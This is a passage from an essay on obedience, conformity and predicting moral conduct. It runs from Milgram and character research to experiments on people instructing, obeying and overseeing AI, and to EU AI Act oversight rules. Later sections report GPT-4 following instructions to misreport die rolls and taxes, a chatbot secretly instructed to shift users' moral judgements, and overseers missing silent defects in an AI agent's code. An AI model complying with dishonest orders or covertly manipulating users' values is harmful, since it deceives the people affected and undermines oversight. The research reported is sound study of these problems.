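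Training junior staff also leaves the hierarchy in place. Simply Psychology describes a review of 11 interview-based studies, covering 504 healthcare workers, which found that hierarchy made them less willing to speak up. These are self-reports, but they agree with the effect of the physician's manner in the resuscitation study. Training superiors to invite objections might therefore help. Trapp's offer shows the limits of this approach. He invited his men to refuse and protected the first one who did, but most still took part.

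### Agreement and conflict with the laboratory

The clearest finding shared by field and laboratory evidence is that colleagues influence moral behaviour, for good or ill. Most of the nurses who could consult colleagues refused to give the overdose, and the maintenance worker's refusal helped end the hoax in Kentucky. At Józefów, ten or twelve men stepped out only after one had gone first, though Trapp's defence of him may have encouraged them as much as his example did. Colleagues also kept men in the firing squads. Policemen swore at a comrade who was avoiding the shooting, and some men stayed because they feared the others would despise them.

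The two cases differ in how much a few dissenters achieved. Obedience almost disappeared when two fellow teachers defied Milgram's experimenter, but after a dozen men refused in front of the battalion, most of the others still went on to kill. The example may have had much less effect on the policemen because they lived together and anyone who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades, whereas Milgram's participants would never see their fellow teachers again.

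Distance from the authority also seems to have mattered less outside the laboratory. Obedience fell steeply when Milgram's experimenter left the room, but nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger on the telephone. Trapp stayed away from the forest all day, though other officers and sergeants were there. Milgram's experimenter had no power over participants once the session ended, whereas a nurse who refused a doctor would still have to work with doctors, and the policemen remained under their officers' command.

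In both settings, people found it easier to do harm when someone else did the worst part. Milgram's participants were most obedient when another person pressed the switch. After Józefów, the battalion often surrounded ghettos while auxiliaries from elsewhere drove the Jews onto trains to the death camps. Decades later, the policemen described these deportations with little sense of responsibility, saying they had only been in the cordon.

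## Predicting conduct from what people say and from their record

In nearly every situation studied so far, some people resisted the pressure and others gave in. Anyone who needs people who will resist could ask candidates what they would do, give them a personality test, or look at their past behaviour.

### Forecasts of obedience

Before his experiments, Milgram gave fourteen Yale psychology students a detailed description of the procedure and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The students predicted that between 0 and 3 would continue to 450 volts. Milgram also asked psychiatrists, who expected most people to stop by 150 volts and about one in a thousand to reach 450. According to Haslam and colleagues, 62.5 per cent reached 450 volts in the baseline version, about 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate. The psychiatrists were right that 150 volts would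 be a turning point but greatly overestimated how many people would refuse there.

People are even more optimistic about themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute presentation of the procedure, without the results. They then asked the respondents which switch the average participant would press last, and which one they would press last themselves.

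| Respondents | Average person's last switch | Own last switch |
|---|---|---|
| 475 who had not heard of the experiment | 161 volts | 94 volts |
| 89 who had heard of it | 203 volts | 111 volts |

People who knew about Milgram's work expected more obedience from others, but not significantly more from themselves. Because there were only 89 of them, the true difference in how far people expected to go themselves could be almost 40 volts, but even then those who knew the work would expect to stop before the learner first demanded to be released. In laboratory studies in the same country, about nine in ten people pressed the 150-volt switch.

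Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Economists, for example, did not predict that people would return lost wallets more often when the wallets held more money. But a forecast can be wrong about everyone and still be useful for choosing between people. If everyone underestimates the strongest shock they will give by 200 volts, those who name the lowest voltages will still stop first. To find out whether answers rank people correctly, researchers have to question people and then watch the same people act.

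### The same dilemma on paper and in the laboratory

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared students' moral judgements with their behaviour in a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several victims by redirecting a danger towards one. Students first read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save more. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, but the machine never delivered a shock.

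Sixteen per cent of the students did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent of another 83 students who only read a description of the choice. Nobody pressured the first group either way, and the experimenter had told them that the study was not about obedience. People can therefore decide differently when they face a choice than when they imagine it, even without situational pressure.

The students' earlier ratings did not reliably predict who would press the real button. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing to press by 2.14 among students who only read about the mice. Among those who faced the cages, the factor was 1.35, which was not distinguishable from no effect. Scales of empathy, moral identity and psychopathic traits did not predict the real decision either. However, students who had approved of sacrificing one to save more had fewer doubts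 and felt less uncomfortable.

This is weaker evidence against hypothetical questions than it first appears. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the factor of 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the true value could be as high as the 2.14 found when the choice was hypothetical. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference between the two groups and found it was not significant. In reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to settle the point.

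The students also doubted the set-up, and on average put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent. Bostyn and colleagues argue that the students' strong discomfort shows the set-up was convincing, but people in the virtual obedience experiments were also uncomfortable, even though they knew nobody was suffering. A better defence is that the results did not depend on how sceptical the students were.

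The gap between answers and actions may also vary with the type of harm. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared imaginary and real choices, using decisions that affected how many meals a charity would give to children. The results differed from those with mice. In an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to hurt others for money when the money and the pain were real than when they were imaginary. This gap is more worrying because it means people underestimated how much temptation would affect them.

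*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a later, larger study with human volunteers, in which 794 participants could either let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did, according to the paper. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes the same link as "only very modest". Asking people what they would do therefore gives some indication of what they will do, at least when the real choice closely resembles the question and comes two weeks later.

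Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched. This sounds as if most people were consistent, but Bostyn says that the first decision gave no information about the second. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 79 per cent of people choose the same option each time, and that each person's two choices are unrelated. The share who switch will then be:

2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33

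Because one option was popular, two thirds of people would repeat their choice by chance. Many of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they may have been following a consistent principle even though their button presses alone looked inconsistent.

### Records of past conduct

What people have done in one situation can be a weak guide to what they will do in another. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their original answers. Children who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely to cheat on another. The correlations were typically about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

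In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed such findings in *Personality and Assessment*. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, summarises the critics' argument that personality traits hardly matter because correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two different situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Mischel later wrote that his book had upset people by suggesting that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places. He came to look for it in how each person's behaviour varies across situations. A child who cheats whenever she competes with classmates but never when she works alone is behaving consistently, even if her average honesty is unremarkable.

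Seymour Epstein instead replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person for the same reason that a single question is a poor exam. Whether a child cheats on a given day depends on her character, but also on whether she slept badly, knew the answers or sat near the teacher. Over many occasions, these other influences tend to cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how quickly this happens. If single acts correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* acts is:

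*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here means the correlation between that average and the average of another *k* acts by the same people. For 25 acts that correlate at 0.20, the calculation is:

*R* = (25 × 0.20) ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.20) = 5 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 0.86

So an average of 25 acts can be a dependable measure even when the correlation between any two of them looks negligible. A teacher who has watched a class for a year may know very well which children are generally honest.

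Predicting the next act is much harder, because the chance influences on a single act don't average out. The correlation between an average of *k* acts and one further act is √(*r* × *R*), which for 25 acts is √(0.20 × 0.86) ≈ 0.42.

| Past acts in the record | Correlation with the average of as many further acts | Correlation with the next single act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
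| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can never exceed √0.20, or about 0.45, however long the record is. Epstein and Mischel were therefore both right, but about different predictions, because a long record is an excellent guide to someone's overall conduct but only a mediocre guide to what they will do next.

The formula also assumes that the next act correlates with past acts as strongly as they correlate with each other. An accountant's 25 honest expense claims were made on ordinary days. If the act to be predicted is defying a chief executive who wants to hide a loss, the correlation could be well below 0.42.

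### Comparing traits with situations

Funder questions whether a correlation of 0.40 is small. By one common conversion, it lets an employer predict correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Funder and Daniel Ozer also converted some famous effects of situations into correlations. The learner's isolation had an effect of 0.42 on obedience, and the experimenter's proximity had an effect of 0.36. Both are about as large as Mischel's upper limit for the effect of traits on behaviour. Being in a hurry had an effect of 0.39 on helping. A large review of experiments in social psychology found an average effect of only 0.21.

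This comparison refutes the idea that situations are always powerful and traits always weak. It does not show that they are equally powerful, because the size of a situational effect depends on which situations a researcher compares. Calculated in a similar way, the correlation is about 0.55 when Milgram's baseline version is compared with the one with two defiant peers, and about 0.90 when the versions with the lowest and highest obedience are compared. Trait correlations likewise depend on how much the people in a study differ from one another.

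Behaviour can also depend on both traits and situations. W. W. Norton gives the example of someone who talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but is the most talkative person in both places. Psychologists call this relative consistency. It can help an employer choose between two candidates, but it doesn't show that either will meet a fixed standard. Under severe pressure, two managers may both lie, even if the more honest one still lies less.

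### Personality tests for honesty

The most promising test for predicting dishonesty measures a trait called Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be fair and sincere even when exploiting others would be safe and profitable. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes research in which people with higher scores cheated less across six studies, and a large re-analysis that found a medium to large relationship between the trait and dishonesty.

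Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, found no such relationship among 63 students, mostly of sport science. The students reported their own results in a picture puzzle, a throwing task and a strength test, and earned more for better results. The researchers knew the true results, and half of the picture pairs had no differences to find. A sample this small gave the study only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies. Students who were more inclined to present themselves in a socially desirable way exaggerated more, which is a reason for caution about relying on candidates' descriptions of themselves.

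The students' behaviour was more informative, because how much each student exaggerated stayed fairly stable across the three tasks. That is more consistency than Hartshorne and May found, perhaps because all three tasks offered the same temptation, in the same laboratory, for similarly small sums.

A test that predicts cheating for a few euros may not predict who will withstand pressure. Honesty did not detectably protect the Swiss leaders from the effect of power, and standard personality scales did not reliably separate obedient from defiant participants in Elms's study, though both studies could have missed a moderate effect. For now, there is much better evidence that tests can identify people who are honest in ordinary conditions than that they can identify people who will stay honest under pressure.

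### The philosophical dispute over character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research to challenge the idea of character itself. Their argument, known as situationism, concerns robust or global traits, such as being honest across all kinds of situations that call for honesty. If most people had such traits, small changes in circumstances should not much affect whether they help a sick man or torture a stranger. Experiments suggest that such changes do have a large effect, so most people probably lack these traits.

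Situationists can still accept that people have highly local traits. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* points out that, on their view, general descriptions of people as honest or compassionate are unreliable. A person might be honest in examinations and about money but not about her own mistakes, so calling her "honest" would lead an employer to expect too much.

Harman and Doris also concluded that virtue-based ethical theories, especially Aristotelian ones, were in trouble. According to *How little we know about character* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the debate that followed produced more than 50 articles and at least a dozen books. Much of this debate concerns three replies.

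One reply in defence of virtue theory is that virtue is rare. Aristotelians never claimed that most people were virtuous, so an experiment in which most people behave badly cannot refute them. Even in the most obedient version of Milgram's experiment, 3 of 40 participants refused, and some of them could have had a robust commitment against hurting the learner. But anyone who would refuse in every version must also refuse in that one, which limits such people to about 7.5 per cent, or at most about 20 per cent after allowing for the small sample. The reply therefore protects the theory, but it also implies that virtue is a poor basis for predicting what most people will do.

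A second reply is that researchers and participants may see a situation differently. A seminary student who walks past a groaning man without realising that he needs help has not shown a lack of compassion, and neither has a participant who sincerely trusts the experimenter's assurance that the shocks do no lasting damage. This is a fair objection to counting every shock as a moral failure, but taken too far it would excuse almost anything, because people can usually find a reading of events on which they did nothing wrong. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person needs practical wisdom to see what a situation requires. If the shocks had been real, the learner would have suffered the same harm whether the participant lacked compassion or judgement.

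Critics also object that Milgram, like Darley and Batson, observed each person once, and nobody can measure consistency from a single act. That is true for individuals, but group results can still put a minimum on how many people are inconsistent. In Milgram's baseline version, 62.5 per cent of people obeyed, compared with 10 per cent when two peers refused. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 52.5 per cent of people would obey in one version and refuse in the other. The groups were small, so the true figure could be somewhat lower, but it would still be a large minority. Hartshorne and May, who tested the same children repeatedly, also found little consistency between different kinds of test.

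The philosopher Christian Miller (2023; not the Miller who reviewed Burger's experiment) thinks most people have a mixed character, and rejects the usual division into the virtuous, the strong-willed, the weak-willed and the vicious. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology*, he agrees with the situationists that few people have the traditional virtues or vices, but insists that most have global traits that make their behaviour consistent. These traits lead to good conduct in some situations and bad conduct in others. Someone strongly disposed to avoid embarrassment, for example, might return a lost wallet in front of colleagues but keep giving shocks in front of an experimenter.

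If Miller is right, most everyday judgements that a person is honest or cruel are false. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues instead that people's judgements of one another's character reflect real psychological differences, and that his evidence leaves out the kinds of compassion people care about most. A stranger's failure to help in a brief experiment is weak evidence of whether he looks after a sick friend for months. The disagreement is partly about what behaviour the word "compassionate" implies. People who know someone well may accurately describe how she usually treats others but be unable to predict what she would do in Milgram's laboratory.

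### Choosing someone for a rare, decisive moment

A numerical example shows how much selecting people by their record might help. Suppose that 37.5 per cent of applicants would refuse a seriously wrong order, as in Milgram's baseline version. An employer has a record of 25 relevant acts for each applicant and hires only from the tenth with the best records. If the record correlates at 0.42 with how applicants would respond to the order, and people's tendencies follow a bell curve, about 67 per cent of those hired would refuse. This is a large improvement, but a third would still obey. If the record comes from calmer situations and the correlation is only 0.20, about 51 per cent would refuse.

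In Milgram's experiments, two defiant peers raised the refusal rate to 90 per cent among participants not selected for their character. An employer cannot simply copy this, because somebody has to be the first to refuse. But it suggests that choosing colleagues and working conditions can matter at least as much as choosing the person.

Employers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes in judging integrity. A decisive moment may come once in a career or never, so a company could use a worthless integrity test for twenty years without noticing. Job performance is easier to judge because it is mostly an average over many days. A company that hires salespeople badly will see it in the sales figures, and some kinds of employment test predict job performance well, with an average correlation of 0.41 in one review.

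The best available evidence would be how a person acted in situations like the one in question, with a similar authority, similar consequences for refusing and similar uncertainty about the harm. Someone who once stopped a profitable project over a safety concern, against her manager's wishes, has given stronger evidence than someone with a spotless record who never faced such a test. But this is one act, and she might have acted differently under another manager or with more to lose. Researchers do not know how often a person who refuses once would refuse again, because participants who had been through Milgram's experiment would know what a second session was testing.

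## Experiments with people who instruct, follow or supervise AI

Researchers have begun to repeat the older experiments with an AI system or a robot in one of the roles. A person can instruct the system, follow its instructions, listen to its opinion or check its work. Each position brings a different kind of pressure, though some of the experiments involve hardly any.

### Giving instructions

Milgram's participants were most obedient when somebody else pressed the shock switch. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also cheat more when a machine does it for them. The research comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

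Many of the studies used the die-roll task, in which participants roll a die in private, report the number and earn one US cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, they earn 35 cents on average if they report honestly and 60 cents if they always report a six. These sums are tiny, but in earlier research behaviour in this task predicted whether people dodged fares or misbehaved at school.

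In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Those who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | Told it which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
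| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did so, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study.

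Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as cheats, and that vague instructions let them cheat without seeing themselves that way. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. This fits the reluctance of employees in the wallet experiment to feel like thieves. But honesty also fell from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Those participants had to spell out every false report, so vagueness does not explain the drop. Handing over the task seems to make cheating easier even when the instructions are explicit.

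Some people who moved the dial slightly towards profit may not have thought of this as an order to lie. However, the results were similar when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

People do not seem much more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for a human or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between the two. A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax task, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of what they had earned and a human to declare 85 per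 cent. The way of giving instructions therefore mattered far more than whether the assistant was a machine. But nobody used a dial to instruct a human, so people might be just as willing to give a human assistant a vague profit target.

Human assistants followed dishonest instructions less often than machine assistants did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and offered them a bonus for following them. Among those asked to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent complied, compared with 93 per cent for the language model GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. More than half of the human assistants refused a dishonest order even though refusing cost them money. They were under less pressure than Milgram's participants, because the order was a written message from a stranger and nobody stood by to tell them to continue.

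A person who wants to cheat through an assistant doesn't need to find a human willing to help if a machine will comply. GPT-4 and the three other models in these studies are now well behind the leading ones, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave. Warnings against dishonesty reduced compliance. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and was added to the end of each user's instruction, but someone would have to write a new one for every task.

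### Taking instructions

For *Obedience to robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place in the 150-volt procedure. Twenty people took orders from the robot and twenty from a professor. Obedience was very high in both groups, and the researchers found no difference between them. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a huge difference. If two of the twenty refused the professor, which is the usual rate in Polish studies, nine would have had to refuse the robot for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Participants may also have seen the robot as the researchers' equipment, in which case they were still obeying the researchers.

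In a later experiment, participants did the tedious task of changing the extensions of computer files, and either a robot or a human experimenter urged them on if they stopped for more than ten seconds. SWPS University reports obedience rates of 63 per cent with the robot and 75 per cent with the human. People supervised by the robot changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the others. They also took more than three times as long per file on average, but a few very slow people may have distorted that figure, since the gap in the number of files was much smaller. Because the task harmed nobody, the experiment shows how well a robot can keep people working but reveals little about whether they would do wrong for it.

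Four online experiments with about 1,700 people in total used unethical instructions. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a pay cut for a single parent. After they named an amount, their supervisor told them to cut the pay by $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. On average, participants moved 31 per cent of the way towards the supervisor's figure when the supervisor was human, and 24 per cent when it was an AI. In the last experiment, participants thought they were recommending a bonus for a real person, and they moved 40 per cent of the way for a human supervisor and 29 per cent for an AI.

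The AI may have had less influence mainly because people discount any superior, human or machine, who seems unable to think a decision through. A human supervisor whom the researchers described as lacking empathy and foresight had no more influence than the AI did. However, an AI that had a human voice and could supposedly feel emotions had no more influence than a cruder one.

These results do not contradict the shock experiment. The effect of an AI supervisor was fairly small, with a *d* of 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the last, and a comparison of two groups of twenty would almost certainly not have detected it. The pay experiments also let people comply partly, whereas participants in Grzyb and his co-workers' experiment had to press the next switch or refuse. Even with an AI supervisor, people recommended a larger pay cut than they had first thought right.

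### Hearing advice

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI's opinion with that of a human majority. Their 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas. A control group heard nobody else's opinion. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates and heard four of them answer first, much as in Asch's design. Two more groups heard answers from a supposed AI, which in one group also gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The AI's answers were recordings in a robotic voice, played by a hidden assistant. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the AI gave an answer that most people would reject.

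The AI that gave reasons influenced participants about as much as the human majority did, and the AI that gave none influenced them less. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the averages were 1.23 for the AI with reasons, 1.12 for the majority and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. Venerina and colleagues do not explain clearly how they chose the answers they measured conformity against, so the order of the groups is more informative than the numbers.

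Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56 per cent of the time in the human group, 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI with reasons, and 0.8 per cent in the group that heard it without them. The human majority seems to have changed mainly what people were willing to say aloud. One participant who had heard the AI without reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The earlier Zoom experiment on moral dilemmas did not ask for private answers, so it left open whether people had changed their minds or only their spoken answers.

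The experiment compared six confederates who gave no reasons with one AI that did, so it does not show that people trust an AI's moral judgement as much as a group's. A single person who gave the same reasons might have been just as persuasive as the AI.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues studied whether such changes last. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

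| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ratings of the cases discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

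The design is weak because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat a questionnaire. The neutral cases do not rule out this drift as the explanation, since their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues state that additional analyses excluded it, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would have been a better test.

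Neither study shows people giving up a commitment under pressure the way Milgram's participants did. Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument may have been persuaded by a good reason or fooled by a bad one. Either way, they would act on the new judgement without feeling any conflict, and an overseer persuaded in this way would see nothing to resist.

### Checking an AI's work

People who supervise an AI system are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

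*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The bias towards the AI's suggestions was weaker among very experienced radiologists, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

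Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but there were too few cases to test this reliably.

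*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with an AI, and the public did so in 9 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

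Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better at judging when to trust an AI. But the cadets were also better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice trials. The public identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they had also tested the public three years before the cadets.

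They also conclude that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading, because the analysis appears to include trials where the AI agreed with the participant. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If the trials with agreement were included, many of the people who supposedly rejected correct advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

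One likely reason the experiments' results differ so much is that only some participants formed their own view first. The pathologists and the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists seem to have seen its suggestion while they worked. Committing to an answer first also helped Deutsch and Gerard's students resist the group. However, people who stick to their first answer will also ignore good advice.

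The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. The radiologists are an important exception, and the same pattern of errors might be more common in hospitals than the survey suggests.

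Expert supervision can work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of a medical language model's responses contained clinically significant false statements. They identified most of these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The model also tended to correct itself when they questioned it. But the 6.5 per cent figure is based on the cardiologists' reports, so it may exclude errors nobody noticed.

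### Failing to notice and failing to act

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the success of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Most experiments record only the final answer, which does not show where an overseer went wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process in *Looks Fine to Me*.

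Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each supervised an AI agent through six short coding tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which meant it passed the tests but did not meet all the requirements. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent before handing in the work. The table covers the 71 tasks with a silent defect for which the researchers had a result.

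| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. They had recognised only four of the 43 defects that remained, and may have tried and failed to repair those four. Most people had made some effort, but in 23 tasks they only did something general, such as running the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced the evidence they needed but misread it.

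Participants' confidence did not help identify the failures. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

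Participants fixed 28 per cent of the defects in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They checked no more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The figure of 1 in 11 comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades after a single success.

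The exact rates would probably not carry over to real work. The defects varied greatly in difficulty, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) object that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks like these. Real overseers may also do worse if defects are rarer in their work than in the experiment, where a third of the tasks contained a hidden one. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more mistakes with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. As AI systems improve, their remaining errors may also become harder to notice.

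Many of Hofling's nurses failed in the same way, whereas Fred Prozi knew that something was wrong and continued anyway. In these AI experiments, no manager or group pressed overseers to approve work they knew was faulty. Few people noticed a defect and left it in place, but that is not evidence that overseers would resist such pressure.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied whether overseers feel responsible for what they approve. In the experiment, 274 people monitored videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. An AI let some participants choose from all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

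People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. Having more than two made no significant difference. People with one action also chose faster and made fewer mistakes, which was inevitable because the AI had already removed the wrong answers. The finding on responsibility agrees with Caspar's results on people acting under orders, but it does not show that feeling less responsible changes what overseers do.

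Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The group with one action did so 22 times. Even if all 22 rejections came in the last situation, about two thirds of the group did not reject an action that crashed the drone. But these participants could not have known that the action would cause a crash, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

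## Human oversight as the law requires it and as workplaces practise it

The people who supervised code and drones in those experiments had no employer with a stake in their decisions. Outside the laboratory, an overseer usually works for the organisation that wants to use the AI system, so her freedom to stop it depends partly on her managers. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do, but its oversight rules do not apply yet.

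### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment and policing tools. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Three of the five abilities it lists for overseers concern knowledge: understanding the system's limits and monitoring its operation, interpreting its output correctly, and staying aware of automation bias. The other two are disregarding or reversing any output, and halting the system with a stop button or something similar.

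Knowing about a bias may not do much to prevent it, just as knowing about Milgram's work did not make Polish adults expect significantly more obedience from themselves.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system's use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not explain what "authority" and "support" mean when an overseer and her manager disagree. A manager could give her the formal power to stop the system and still make her regret using that power. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for saying too little about the quality of oversight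 and the overseer's place in an organisation.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

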